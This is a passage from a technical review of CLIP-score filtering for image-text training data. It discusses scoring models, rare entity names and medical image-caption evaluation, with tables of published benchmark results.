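| BLIP ViT-B/16 | 14.3% | 23.5% |
| BLIP ViT-L/16 | 13.3% | 23.1% |
| BLIP2 ViT-L/14 | 14.0% | 22.8% |
| BLIP2 ViT-G/14 | 14.1% | 23.4% |

The best scoring model depended on the test, and larger models did not make consistently better filters. Filtering with CLIP scores tended to give better results on ImageNet, which has many fine distinctions such as dog breeds, while BLIP scores tended to work better for finding captions. Wu and colleagues suggest that BLIP models have seen fewer concepts because they trained on less data. Many of the differences are only a few tenths of a point, and the tables don't show how much results vary between training runs. But results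 from the larger pool also show no advantage for the larger of OpenAI's two models. Shechter and Carmon got 28.2% on ImageNet after filtering with ViT-B/32 and 26.7% with the larger ViT-L/14, and Wang and colleagues had found a similar gap.

In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) had already found no correlation between a CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy and how well it filters training data. They filtered the 128-million-pair pool with many different CLIP models, trained a new model on each selection, and compared the new model's ImageNet accuracy with that of the model used as the filter. One model with an ImageNet accuracy 30% below that of OpenAI's models filtered the data as well as they did.

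Fang and colleagues found that clean training data mattered much more. They trained scoring models on 10 million pairs, starting with only pairs from CC12M, a filtered collection, and replacing a growing share with unfiltered web data. The models' own accuracy fell gradually, but their value as filters dropped as soon as a small share was unfiltered. From then on, filtering with them was only slightly better than not filtering.

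Random mismatches alone wouldn't spoil the ranking of an ideal model. If a share ε of the training images have random texts, a pair's ratio in the formula for an ideal score changes from r in clean data to (1 − ε) r + ε, which changes the scores but not their order. The damage must therefore come from imperfect learning or from junk with a pattern. For example, if product photographs on the web often come with the same advertising phrase, a model trained on them learns to associate the two and gives those pairs a high score. This association lets the junk through the filter but does little harm when the model has to choose between "a dog" and "a cat".

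The same result means a good filter doesn't need a huge training set. Fang and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 on about 30 million pairs from three public collections. A model trained on the data it filtered scored 30.7% on ImageNet, against 28.5% when the filter was OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which was trained on 400 million pairs. For their best filter, they used 357 million pairs with human-verified captions, then fine-tuned it on COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet. In a test on a pool of 1.28 billion pairs, fine-tuning the filter raised the final model's ImageNet accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8%, but its average over 38 tests only from 55.0% to 56.0%. Part of the gain probably comes from selecting more pictures like those in ImageNet, which doesn't help someone collecting tissue slides. Fang and colleagues also found little benefit from changing the size of the scoring model and none from combining several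 models, which is another reason for caution about the gains from mixtures.

Accuracy is still informative when the training data stays the same. Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, trained a ViT-B/32 on 11.5 million unfiltered web pairs, used it to select the top 30%, trained a new model on those, and repeated the process. The average over DataComp's 38 tests rose from 13.5% for the first model to 14.6%, 15.4% and 15.6% for the next three. A model trained on pairs chosen by OpenAI's much larger ViT-L/14 reached 15.8%. Each better model was therefore also a better filter, and a small model trained only on the pool filtered almost as well as OpenAI's. Nicolicioiu and colleagues don't claim that this holds for models with different training data, so their result is compatible with the one from 2023. Accuracy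 is a reasonable way to compare two checkpoints of one model, but not two unrelated models.

A very strict cutoff can hurt training even with a newer scoring model. In a test reported in *InfCLIP*, a CLIP model trained on DataComp's largest pool scored about 8.4 million web pairs. Keeping the top 20% raised ImageNet accuracy from 4.6% to 7.3%, but keeping only the top 5% lowered it to 1.5%. In a separate experiment, the highest-scoring tenth of a collection was worse training data than a tenth from the middle. The paper also warns that a scoring model may undervalue pairs from fields it represents poorly.

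### Newer models

Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's MetaCLIP 2 are obvious candidates to replace the OpenAI models, but apparently no one has published a test that filters a pool with either of them and trains a model on the result. *CompoSET* (2026) tests both on image-text matches that a single edit can break. The largest SigLIP 2 model scored 13.9% and MetaCLIP 2 about 9%, both below the 16.7% expected from guessing. These scores suggest that a newer model won't catch small errors in a caption. They don't show that either model would be a bad filter, because spotting a caption that belongs to another picture is a much easier task.

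Filtering studies still compare against OpenAI's 2021 models. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), the baseline an AI agent has to beat is the top 30% by ViT-L/14 score. Some researchers have moved to multimodal language models, as in *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025). For CLIP scoring of general web data, there is better evidence for a small model trained on clean pairs than for the newest or largest one.

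## Rare entities and unfamiliar names

Clean training data makes a better scoring model, but the model still can't learn a name that hardly ever occurs in the data. The most direct measurements of such names come from *MV-RAG* (Dayani, Benishu and Benaim, 2025), a 3D graphics project that built a system to turn a text prompt into pictures of an object from several sides. The system looks up photographs of the object first, because image generators often replace a rare thing with a common one. The test set contains photographs of 196 objects from Wikimedia Commons, Wikipedia's image library. The language model GPT-4o helped choose the objects, which include rare and extinct animals, uncommon vehicles and some familiar things missing from the system's training data.

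Dayani and colleagues found that CLIP often gave low scores to correct pictures of rare objects, so they checked whether outputs fit their prompts by comparing them with real photographs instead.

### What the rare name adds to the score

Dayani and colleagues report how well real photographs of four objects matched each object's full name and a general word for it. The table gives the averages.

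| Object | Full name | "Dog" or "Car" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucovina Shepherd Dog | 63.59 | 63.41 | 0.18 |
| BMW 319 | 66.33 | 65.14 | 1.19 |
| Airedale Terrier | 89.54 | 64.23 | 25.31 |
| American Hairless Terrier | 83.08 | 64.59 | 18.49 |

They count the first two objects as rare and the two terriers as familiar. All three dogs score about the same with "Dog", so CLIP seems to recognize each as a dog. The breed name raises the score a lot for the terriers but hardly at all for the Bucovina Shepherd. If we take the highest score among the photographs instead of the average, "Dog" scores slightly higher than "Bucovina Shepherd Dog", at 67.45 against 67.16.

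The paper doesn't state the scale of these scores. They are too high to be cosines multiplied by 100 and are probably CLIPScores multiplied by 100, which convert to cosines when divided by 250. On that assumption, the average cosine is 0.254 for the Bucovina Shepherd and 0.358 for the Airedale. LAION's English cutoff of 0.28 would then discard a typical Bucovina photograph captioned with the correct breed name and keep a typical Airedale photograph. But that cutoff is for ViT-B/32, and Dayani and colleagues don't say which CLIP model they used. If they used ViT-L/14, a score of 0.254 would pass DataComp's cutoff.

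By the formula for an ideal score, with a scale factor of 100, the Airedale's gap of 0.101 means that the breed name fits about one dog picture in 25,000, which is believable. The Bucovina Shepherd's gap of 0.0007 would mean that its name fits more than nine out of ten dog pictures. That is far too many for one breed, and it shows that the model barely distinguishes the name from "dog".

The comparison covers only four objects, and the choice of photographs may exaggerate the contrast. Dayani and colleagues took the pictures for their set of everyday objects from LAION-400M, which contains only image-caption pairs with a CLIP score of at least 0.3. If the terrier photographs came from there too, the filter had already removed many that score badly with their captions. The name "American Hairless Terrier" also describes the dog's appearance, so the photographs could score well with it even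 if the model had learned nothing about the breed.

The comparison also leaves out the most important case for a filter, a photograph of a dog of another breed captioned "Bucovina Shepherd Dog". If that pair scores as high as the correct one, no cutoff can separate them.

### Wrong pictures with higher scores

Dayani and colleagues show three cases in which a visibly wrong generated picture got a higher CLIP score than a real photograph of the same subject. The subjects include two uncommon dog breeds, the Kai Ken and the Austrian Pinscher. The generated pictures came from MVDream, which doesn't look up photographs. The researchers suggest that CLIP has learned too little about these subjects, and that generators of this kind learn to produce whatever CLIP associates with a name, even when the association is wrong.

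These are three selected examples, so they don't tell us how often this happens. But they suggest that CLIP scores can mislead when used to compare image generators on unusual subjects, because a generator could get the best score by drawing a generic dog. In a separate test, 30 people rated pictures of eight objects from the collection on a scale from 1 to 5. MVDream averaged below 2 for both realism and agreement with the prompt, while MV-RAG averaged above 4 for both. The raters first saw two real photographs of each object, whereas a CLIP score is computed without them.

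Dayani and colleagues ran a broader search test that used the prompts for the whole collection. They mixed their photographs with COCO's everyday scenes and searched for each object by name. They measured precision at 5, the share of the first five results that are correct.

| Search method | Precision at 5 |
|---|---|
| CLIP, name compared with images | 0.54 |
| CLIP, name compared with captions | 0.73 |
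| SigLIP, name compared with images | 0.79 |
| Keyword search in captions | 0.85 |

Nearly half of CLIP's top results were wrong. SigLIP, a similar Google model, did much better on the same images, so the failure depends heavily on the model. BM25, a keyword search method that ignores what words mean, did best. It counts the words that a query and a caption share and gives more weight to words that few captions contain. With that weighting, "Bucovina" is the most useful word in the query, while CLIP makes almost no use of it.

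Qwen-VL, a multimodal language model, wrote the captions, so the two caption methods benefited from any information about the objects that the model had learned or been given. A web filter also can't simply switch to keyword search, because the alt-text already contains the name and the filter has to check whether the picture shows the named object.

### Little-known entries in an encyclopedia

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger set of rare names in *Light Up the Shadows*. They wanted to add pictures to CN-DBpedia, a large Chinese database of people, places, species and other entities. They called an entity "long-tailed" if its entry had fewer than 100,000 views. For each one, they ran an image search and kept the top result if a program found the entity in the image's caption. In a manual check of 100 entities, 98% of the accepted images were correct. The final collection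 has 25,166 image-text pairs, of which 2,517 were test cases.

In the main test, a model gets one name and 50 images and has to find the image that matches. CLIP ranked the correct image first in 15.45% of cases, compared with 2% for guessing, and in the top ten in 52%. Zhang and colleagues then added broader concepts to each name, for example "singer, actor, director" after "Jay Chou". This method, called COG, raised CLIP's results to 33.65% for first place and 85% for the top ten. ALIGN, a CLIP-like model, improved by almost the same amount.

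Some of this gain could come from training, because COG also fine-tunes the model on about 20,000 pairs from the collection. The paper doesn't say whether the CLIP that scored 15.45% had similar training, but another test suggests that it did. In that test, the model judged pairs one at a time, half of them wrong, and accepted every pair whose raw output was above zero. The original CLIP almost never gives a negative cosine, so it would have accepted nearly every pair. The baseline without added concepts rejected about 47% of the wrong pairs, which would be hard to explain without some training.

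A smaller comparison, on about 100 search results, separates the effects of training and concepts more clearly. Accepting every result was right 61.1% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a CLIP fine-tuned with names alone and 81.1% for the full COG method. Both training and concepts seem to help, although the last two figures differ by only seven or eight entities.

It is less certain that COG recognizes the entities themselves, because the 49 wrong images in the main test are random pictures of other entities. Adding "antelope" to the name "klipspringer" is enough to rule out almost all of them, since few show an antelope. But the extra word would also raise the score of a picture of any other antelope. Adding a general concept to a caption should therefore reduce false rejects, but it may also let through pictures of the wrong member of the same group.

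Concepts are more clearly useful when two things share a name. An image search for "Aristoxenus" returns both a person and a butterfly, and "Alexander Hamilton" is the name of both a musician and a politician. The model can't determine from the name alone which one a database entry refers to.

Translation may also have lowered the baseline. Zhang and colleagues translated the names from Chinese to English but didn't measure the effect. An unusual English version of a name might appear on hardly any web pages, whereas concepts such as "singer" or "antelope" are easy to translate. This would make the names look less useful, and the concepts more useful, than they would be in a collection originally in English.

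Some evidence suggests that translating captions into English can raise or lower accuracy. *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* compared a multilingual CLIP with an English one on MaRVL, a set of images and captions that reflect concepts from different cultures. For Tamil, the English model scored 92.8% with translated captions, while the multilingual model scored 85.7% with the originals. For Turkish, the English model did worse, at 87.7% against 93.5%. Random scores would achieve 83% on this test, because a model passes if the higher-scoring image of a correct pair scores higher than the lower-scoring image of an incorrect pair. With the original Swahili captions, the multilingual model reached 85.0%, only two points above chance.

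People also find little-known entities difficult to check when they see only the image and the name. In a further test with 200 pairs, COG was right 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then asked five annotators to review the pairs that COG had rejected. The annotators recovered some correct pairs but accepted so many wrong ones that accuracy fell to 75%. When they also saw how well the image matched each concept, such as "musician" or "English actor", accuracy rose to 83%.

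### How accuracy grows with the number of examples

The usual explanation for these failures is that the model has seen too few examples. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, tested this explanation with 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets. They counted how many training pairs contained each concept in both the text and the image. They searched the texts for the words and used a tagging model for the images, because CLIP itself performed poorly on fine-grained categories. They compared the counts with the results of ten CLIP models trained on four datasets.

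Each tenfold increase in the number of examples raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. The table shows average accuracy by number of examples for models of one size, ViT-B/16.

| Training data | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.3% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| CC-12M | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
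| LAION-400M | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |

With LAION-400M, having about a thousand times as many examples improved performance by 18.6 points, or roughly 6 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, a concept with 10 examples needs 90 more to gain 6 points, and a concept with 1,000 needs 9,000 more. A beetle with only a few dozen photographs on the entire web doesn't have enough for such an increase.

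Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do better on common concepts only because the training data contains near-copies of the test images. They removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images from a set of 200 million and trained a new model. The new model was less accurate, but it still did better on concepts that appeared more often in its training data. The same was true of models trained entirely on artificial images and captions.

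On the left side of the table, concepts with no counted examples in LAION-400M did about as well as those with one to ten, and far better than concepts with no counted examples in the smaller datasets. Some of these zero counts are probably wrong, because Udandarao and colleagues set the tagging model to avoid false hits even if it missed real ones. A large model may also match an unfamiliar name to the right image through related words, or pick the right name because the other names in the test fit the image worse. Comparing names doesn't help a filter, which has only one caption per image.

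A different training dataset may not contain many more examples of a rare concept. More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the data. Their counts in the four datasets were strongly correlated, with coefficients between 0.63 and 0.97, although the datasets differ greatly in size and origin. Scoring models trained on different datasets can therefore all be weak on the same name.

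To test rare concepts directly, Udandarao and colleagues built a benchmark called "Let It Wag!". It has 130,000 images of 290 concepts that are among the rarest in the training data, such as eggnog, letter openers, wormsnakes and the tropical kingbird. Half of the concepts have fewer than about 100 counted examples in LAION-400M. The images are from after January 2023, which makes it less likely that the models had already seen them. All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on this benchmark than on ImageNet.

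| Model and training data | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 63.3% | 33.5% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 75.5% | 45.3% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 75.3% | 51.0% |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp | 79.2% | 63.0% |
| ViT-H/14, data filtered with Fang and colleagues' method | 83.4% | 71.9% |

OpenAI's two models lose about 30 points. The DataComp model is the same size as OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and scores less than 4 points higher on ImageNet but almost 18 points higher on the rare concepts. Someone choosing a model to filter a collection full of unusual names could easily miss this difference if they looked only at ImageNet scores. The newer models therefore seem like better candidates, although Udandarao and colleagues didn't test any of them as filters.

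The gap between the two columns reflects visual similarity as well as rarity. Many of the 290 concepts are bird species or aircraft types, and telling an Airbus A310 from an A300B4 would be difficult even with plenty of examples. The benchmark therefore measures how models do on things that are rare and often hard to tell apart, as many items in specialist collections are.

### Rare concepts that models learn anyway

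Accuracy rises with concept frequency only on average, and individual concepts can be far from the trend. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, found 29 ImageNet classes that occur fewer than ten times in the captions of YFCC-15M. A CLIP model trained only on that dataset still reached at least 50% accuracy on 12 of the 29 when choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its average accuracy across the 29 was about 48%, higher than the 32% to 38% that Udandarao and colleagues list for three YFCC-15M models on ImageNet as a whole.

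Results vary widely among the rarest classes. Potter's wheels reached 72% and Curly-coated Retrievers 6%, each with one matching caption. "Potter's wheel" consists of ordinary words, and the model may have learned enough about pottery and wheels from other captions. That can't explain why the Kuvasz, a large white dog, reached 48% with no matching captions, because nothing in its name suggests what it looks like. The count probably missed some examples. Wen and colleagues searched for synonyms and ignored word order, but they warn that their count can still miss examples.

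Wen and colleagues also ran experiments on why CLIP handles rare classes better than an ordinary image classifier. A classifier compares every training image with all classes at every step, so the common classes constantly influence it. A CLIP batch contains only some of the concepts in the data, so a rare concept often doesn't compete with the most common ones. When they imitated this by showing a classifier only a random selection of classes at each step, its bias toward common classes fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained with simple, uniform captions. CLIP improved further with more descriptive captions and more data.

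CLIP also does better on rare classes when its text encoder has already learned their names. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues took a set of about 450,000 image-text pairs and cut the rare classes to one image each, or to none. A CLIP model trained from scratch on this set failed on those classes. A model that started with the text encoder of a fully trained CLIP did much better. That encoder had already learned how the names relate to other words, so the image encoder could match pictures to them after training on one example or none.

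In models trained on at least 400 million pairs, even the classes with poor results were well separated from most others and were confused mainly with a few very similar ones. Models trained on 12 or 15 million pairs could hardly tell their worst classes from anything else. A large CLIP model may therefore give the name of a rare dog breed a low score for a picture of a bicycle but a high score for a picture of another dog. That is good enough for a filter that only has to remove captions unrelated to their pictures, but not for building a dataset of dog breeds.

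Frequency still matters. Wen and colleagues found lower average accuracy for rare classes across ImageNet as a whole, with a large spread around the average. On bird species, flowers and satellite images, accuracy remained noticeably linked to frequency even in the large models.

A low count is therefore a reason to check a name, but it doesn't show whether CLIP has learned it. A better test is to score a few photographs known to show the thing against its full name, the general word and the names of similar things. If the full name scores barely higher than the general word, as with the Bucovina Shepherd, a low CLIP score is very weak evidence about whether the caption is correct.

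### Finding one entity among two million

Recent work on entity recognition shows that CLIP gets little information from a name alone. In the OVEN benchmark, a system has to name the entity in a photograph. *WikiCLIP* (Ning, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two million Wikipedia entries as possible answers, and OpenAI's ViT-L/14 was right only about 5% of the time. This is far better than guessing, and the task is much harder than judging one caption, but in about 95% of cases at least one wrong entity scored higher than the right one.

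WikiCLIP gives the model more information about each entity by using the text of its Wikipedia article and a photograph. A language model turns the text into vectors, and a CLIP-type image encoder does the same for small patches of the photograph. A small network then uses the patches to select the parts of the text that help identify the entity, and combines them into one vector. The system compares this vector with that of a new photograph by cosine similarity, as in an ordinary CLIP score. During training, Ning and colleagues paired photographs with descriptions of other, similar-looking entities, so the network had to learn which details in the text matter.

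The larger version of WikiCLIP was right in 28.5% of cases on entities missing from its training set and 35.5% on those included. The strongest competitor, AutoVER, generates the name with a 13-billion-parameter language model. It reached 24.5% on new entities but 63.6% on familiar ones. OpenAI's GPT-4V, without special training, reached 19.3% and 29.8% on the same two groups. GPT-4V dates from 2023, so its results are a poor guide to what current multimodal language models can do.

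WikiCLIP can work on entities it wasn't trained on, even after training on relatively few. On another benchmark, InfoSeek, a version trained on about 700 entities scored 56% on new ones, compared with 58% after training on all 7,943. This is encouraging for rare names, since many things that hardly appear in web captions have an encyclopedia article and at least one photograph.

A reference photograph helps even without the rest of the method. Ning and colleagues quote results for ordinary CLIP matching on two sets of questions about Wikipedia entities. The first row gives results for matching the new photograph with text about each entity, and the second for matching it with a photograph of each entity.

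| CLIP compares the photograph with | InfoSeek, 100,000 entities | E-VQA, 2 million entities |
|---|---|---|
| text | 32.0% | 3.3% |
| another photograph | 45.9% | 13.3% |

Much of the difficulty with rare entities is in connecting text to appearance. CLIP can often recognize that two photographs show the same kind of thing even when it can't match the thing to its name. Dayani and colleagues relied on this when they replaced the CLIP score with comparisons between images.

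The image encoder still limits how well rare entities can be told apart. If it gives two beetles the same embedding, neither a better description nor a reference photograph will separate them. When Ning and colleagues replaced OpenAI's ViT-L with EVA-CLIP 8B, a far larger model, WikiCLIP's accuracy on InfoSeek rose from 41.6% to 61.2%. Replacing a CLIP text encoder with a language model brought a much smaller gain, from 58.1% to 61.2%.

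The method requires a manageable amount of computation for a fixed list of entities. Preparing the two million entries took six hours on eight A100 GPUs, and each new photograph then takes about 14 milliseconds. Ning and colleagues tested only recognition, so it is still unknown how many false accepts and false rejects the method would avoid in a web filter, where the alt-text may name something that has no Wikipedia article.

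## Medical and scientific terminology

An encyclopedia article can help a model connect a beetle's name to its appearance, but a medical caption usually contains more than a name. It may give the side of the body, the severity, and what the doctor looked for but didn't find. "Small left pleural effusion" means a little fluid around the left lung, so the caption is wrong if the fluid is on the right. "No pleural effusion" shares two of those words but means there is no such fluid. The images are also hard to tell apart, because two patients' chest X-rays look much more alike than two random photographs from the web.

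*Beyond Symmetric Alignment* (Gambetti, Soares et al., 2026) measured how well 13 general models, including OpenAI's CLIP and SigLIP 2, separate matching image-text pairs from mismatched ones. On everyday photographs, the average cosine similarity was 0.202 higher for matching pairs. On two medical collections, it was only 0.039 higher. A cutoff could still separate matching from mismatched medical pairs if scores vary little within each group, but the averages don't show that variation.

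The models also searched for the text that belongs to each image. They ranked the right text first in about 4% of cases on ROCO, a collection of radiology images with captions, and almost never on MIMIC-CXR, a hospital collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. These figures depend on how many texts the models choose from, and the average was only 19% even on COCO's everyday photographs.

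The MIMIC-CXR result also looks worse than it is, because many reports are identical. *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic* (Ko and Park, 2025) counted 15,829 reports in the MIMIC-CXR training data that read "No acute cardiopulmonary process". Thousands of other patients' reports correctly describe a normal X-ray, but the search test accepts only the patient's own. The gap of 0.039 has the same problem, because some of the "mismatched" reports also describe the X-ray correctly.

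Routine reports would get low scores even from an ideal model. Ko and Park write that normal cases make up more than three-quarters of the data in general hospitals. If a sentence fits three out of four images, its ratio in the formula for an ideal score is 4/3, which adds only 0.003 to the score of a chance pairing when the scale factor is 100. On the scale of the earlier otterhound example, where a ratio of 1 corresponds to 0.200, the correct report on a normal X-ray would score 0.203. A cutoff of 0.28 would discard all such reports and leave mostly unusual cases.

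### Agreement with expert ratings

*RefineNet* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, MICCAI 2025) provides the most direct comparison of CLIP scores with expert judgment. The paper, presented at a medical imaging conference, describes a filter of the same name. The researchers worked with PMC-OA, a collection of 1.6 million image-text pairs from biomedical papers. Figures in these papers often combine several pictures, and the program that separated them sometimes attached the wrong text, such as pairing a CT scan with a sentence about a genetic mutation.

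Five people with PhDs in biomedicine rated 100 of the pairs. The table shows how well several automatic scores agreed with their ratings. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and Spearman's compares only their order.

| Score | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| CLIPScore | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| BLIP score | 0.65 | 0.60 |
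| RefineNet | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.72 |

CLIPScore is far behind RefineNet on Pearson correlation, but only 0.10 behind when just the order of the scores matters, as it does for a filter that keeps the top half of a collection. With 100 pairs, each of these figures could easily be off by that much. ImageReward, a model trained to predict which generated pictures people prefer, did worst on both measures.

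*RefineNet* doesn't name the CLIP model behind its CLIPScore results. It cites Hessel and colleagues, who used OpenAI's ViT-B/32, and it criticizes CLIPScore for missing medical detail, so the baseline was probably a general model. The paper also describes a CLIP-type model trained on medical data, but that model is a component of the RefineNet system. The conference page lists no code or dataset that would settle the question. The correlation of 0.42 therefore shouldn't be cited as a result for medical CLIP models.

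Zhang and colleagues give the scores of eight example pairs, and a CLIPScore cutoff of 0.6 would sort all eight correctly. The four pairs that people rated at 0.76 or higher have CLIPScores between 0.67 and 0.74, and the four that people rated at 0.38 or lower have CLIPScores between 0.41 and 0.54. These are selected examples, however, and the low-rated ones are very poor. One text consists only of the words "and one with polymyositis". None of the eight pairs shows whether CLIPScore would be lower for a text that called a left kidney a right one.

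### How RefineNet learns to score a pair

RefineNet is meant to give judgments like Gemini's from a small model that a hospital can run on its own computers, without sending patient data to an outside company. Zhang and colleagues first chose image-caption pairs from across the range of CLIPScores, so that the sample would include both good and bad pairs. They then added about 10% deliberately damaged pairs. Some had a caption from another image, some had shuffled or cut-off text, and one had a caption about pneumonia with the words "but actually it's not there" added.

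Gemini 1.5 Flash rated 10,990 image-text pairs from 1 to 100 on image quality, text quality and the consistency between image and text. Zhang and colleagues added CLIPScore as a fourth rating and put all four on a common scale. They used the results to build 4.85 million comparisons, each with a better pair, a worse pair and a margin m that measures how much better the first pair is.

RefineNet takes the image embedding v and the text embedding c from the medical CLIP-type model, which stays unchanged. A small network f turns them into one score:

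score = f(v, c, v ⊙ c).

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two embeddings number by number. The cosine scales both vectors to length 1, multiplies them in the same way, and adds up the products with equal weight. RefineNet can learn to give some products more weight than others for medical pairs. Because it also receives v and c separately, it can raise the score for a sharp picture or a well-written text even if the two don't belong together.

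For each comparison, the training penalty is

−ln σ(score of better pair − score of worse pair − m), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

With a margin of 0.3, the penalty is 0.69 if the better pair leads by 0.3. It falls to 0.13 if the lead is 2.3 and rises to 1.31 if the better pair is behind by 0.7. Training therefore pushes pairs further apart when their ratings differ more.

RefineNet can also inherit Gemini's mistakes. One of the eight examples has a caption about the difficulty of marking "chalkiness" by hand. Chalkiness is a defect of rice grains, so the picture probably shows rice. Gemini's explanation calls it a low-resolution map of Antarctica. Gemini rated the pair's consistency at 20 out of 100, and the human raters also scored it low, so the error counts as agreement between them.

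### CLIPScore as a filter for medical data

Zhang and colleagues also used each score to select half of PMC-OA and trained a new CLIP model on each selection. Recall@10 is the percentage of ROCO images whose own caption is among the model's first ten results. The last column is the average AUC over 12 medical classification tests. An AUC of 50 is equivalent to guessing, and 100 is perfect separation.

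| Training data | Image-to-text Recall@10 | Classification AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 44.2 | 83.5 |
| Random half | 35.2 | 81.8 |
| Top half by BLIP score | 45.7 | 84.2 |
| Top half by CLIPScore | 48.8 | 83.6 |
| Top half by RefineNet | 53.4 | 85.6 |

The half of the data with the highest CLIPScores gave better search results than the whole collection and far better results than a random half. Even the top quarter, at 36.9, beat the random half. CLIPScore was also a better filter for search than the BLIP score, although the BLIP score agreed better with the human raters. Agreement with people on 100 pairs may therefore not predict how well a score will filter data.

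Zhang and colleagues also tested how much RefineNet depends on CLIPScore. They trained versions of RefineNet on different combinations of the four ratings and filtered the data with each version. In the table below, the search figures are averages of image-to-text and text-to-image results, and the other column gives accuracy on questions about medical images.

| Ratings used to train RefineNet | Recall@10 | Questions answered correctly |
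|---|---|---|
| None (all data kept) | 44.7 | 61.3% |
| Gemini's three ratings | 44.2 | 59.9% |
| CLIPScore only | 49.3 | 60.0% |
| All four | 52.1 | 66.1% |

Filtering with Gemini's ratings alone didn't improve search, while filtering with CLIPScore alone provided more than half of the gain. For question answering, neither helped without the other. The search results may favor CLIPScore somewhat, because the final model is a CLIP model and is tested on matching images with captions.

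One reviewer on the conference page called RefineNet's advantage over filters such as CLIPScore "somewhat limited", and two noted that RefineNet hadn't been tested on other collections. CLIPScore seems good enough for a first pass over data as messy as PMC-OA, where many captions are fragments or belong to another picture. A cleaner collection, where the remaining errors are wrong details, would be a harder test.

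### Do medically trained models solve the problem?

Training CLIP on medical images does not guarantee better results. Gambetti and colleagues tested two medical versions on their search task. PubMedCLIP ranked the correct ROCO caption first in 4.7% of cases, barely above the 4.1% average for general models. PLIP, which was built for tissue slides rather than radiology, did so in 0.2%. Both scored zero on MIMIC-CXR.

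Specialization helps when it matches the type of image. *CXR-Retrieve* (Erez, Kimhi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models retrieve chest X-rays that show particular findings. The test used 145 queries, such as "edema", "edema and consolidation" or "edema and no consolidation", to search 5,159 images. The table shows the percentage of the first five results that satisfied the whole query.

| Model | One finding | Two findings | One finding but not another |
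|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 24.0 | 2.7 | 15.1 |
| BiomedCLIP | 22.0 | 5.3 | 16.2 |
| CXR-CLIP | 50.0 | 11.1 | 20.0 |
| CXR-CLIP, fine-tuned on such queries | 48.0 | 19.6 | 42.0 |

BiomedCLIP, trained on many kinds of biomedical images, did about as well as ordinary CLIP. CXR-CLIP, trained on chest X-rays and their reports, was twice as good on queries for single findings. There are only ten such queries, so a difference of 2 points amounts to one image. The reference answers come from a program that read the reports, and some will be wrong.

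Even CXR-CLIP did poorly on queries with two findings. Some of these queries are nearly impossible to answer well because half of the 45 combinations occur in fewer than 50 images. But a report can easily mention five or six findings, and a score that performs poorly on two is unlikely to confirm them all.

*CSEval* (Cronshaw, Vilouras and colleagues, 2026) compared a radiologist's scores with those of BioViL-T, a CLIP-type model for chest X-rays. Both scored the same 310 artificial X-rays, which an image generator had made from 31 prompts, ten for each. One prompt was "severe cardiomegaly" (a greatly enlarged heart). The radiologist gave 0 if a picture didn't match its prompt, 1 if it showed the right disease in the wrong place or with the wrong severity, and 2 for a strong match.

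| Finding in the prompt | BioViL-T | Report-based score | Radiologist (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.81 | 0.53 | 1.70 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.71 | 0.16 | 1.62 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The generator almost never produced a convincing pneumothorax. BioViL-T gave the images meant to show one a slightly higher average score than the images of cloudy areas, even though the radiologist rated the cloudy-area images much higher. BioViL-T's scores also fall in a different range from those of OpenAI's models, so a cutoff of 0.28 would have a different meaning.

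The report-based score is Cronshaw and colleagues' own proposal. A model called MAIRA-2 writes a report on the picture, and a second program extracts the findings, body parts and relations from both the report and the prompt. The score is high if the two lists overlap. If the prompt contains three items, the report five, and two are in both, then 2/5 of the report's items are in the prompt and 2/3 of the prompt's items are in the report. The score combines these shares as

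2 × (2/5) × (2/3) / (2/5 + 2/3) = 0.50.

A picture can lose points for a correct finding that isn't in the prompt. That may be one reason the score for fluid is so low even though the radiologist was mostly satisfied.

Across individual pictures, the rank correlation with the radiologist's ratings (Kendall's τ) was 0.29 for BioViL-T and 0.375 for the report-based score. Neither is high enough to replace an expert. The evidence is also limited because it comes from one radiologist, who knew which disease each picture was supposed to show. The average ratings differ so much between the four diseases that a score could reach a fair correlation just by telling the diseases apart, even if it couldn't identify the better of two pictures of the same disease. Cronshaw and colleagues don't report correlations within each disease.

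### Findings that a report denies

CLIP models generally handle negation poorly, but this matters more in radiology, where reports routinely list what is absent. Ko and Park built a benchmark called CXR-Align to test it. They started with reports on abnormal X-rays and had a language model rewrite them so that each sentence covers one finding. Then they chose a finding that the report affirms and made two altered versions. One leaves the finding out, and the other also adds a sentence denying it. A model passes if it scores the original report higher than the altered one, so random guessing passes half the time. These are the results for MIMIC-CXR.

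| Model | Original against finding denied | Original against finding left out |
|---|---|---|
| BioViL | 60.5% | 61.0% |
| BioViL-T | 64.3% | 65.1% |
| CXR-CLIP | 78.3% | 73.6% |
| CLIP trained on MIMIC-CXR | 75.4% | 72.4% |
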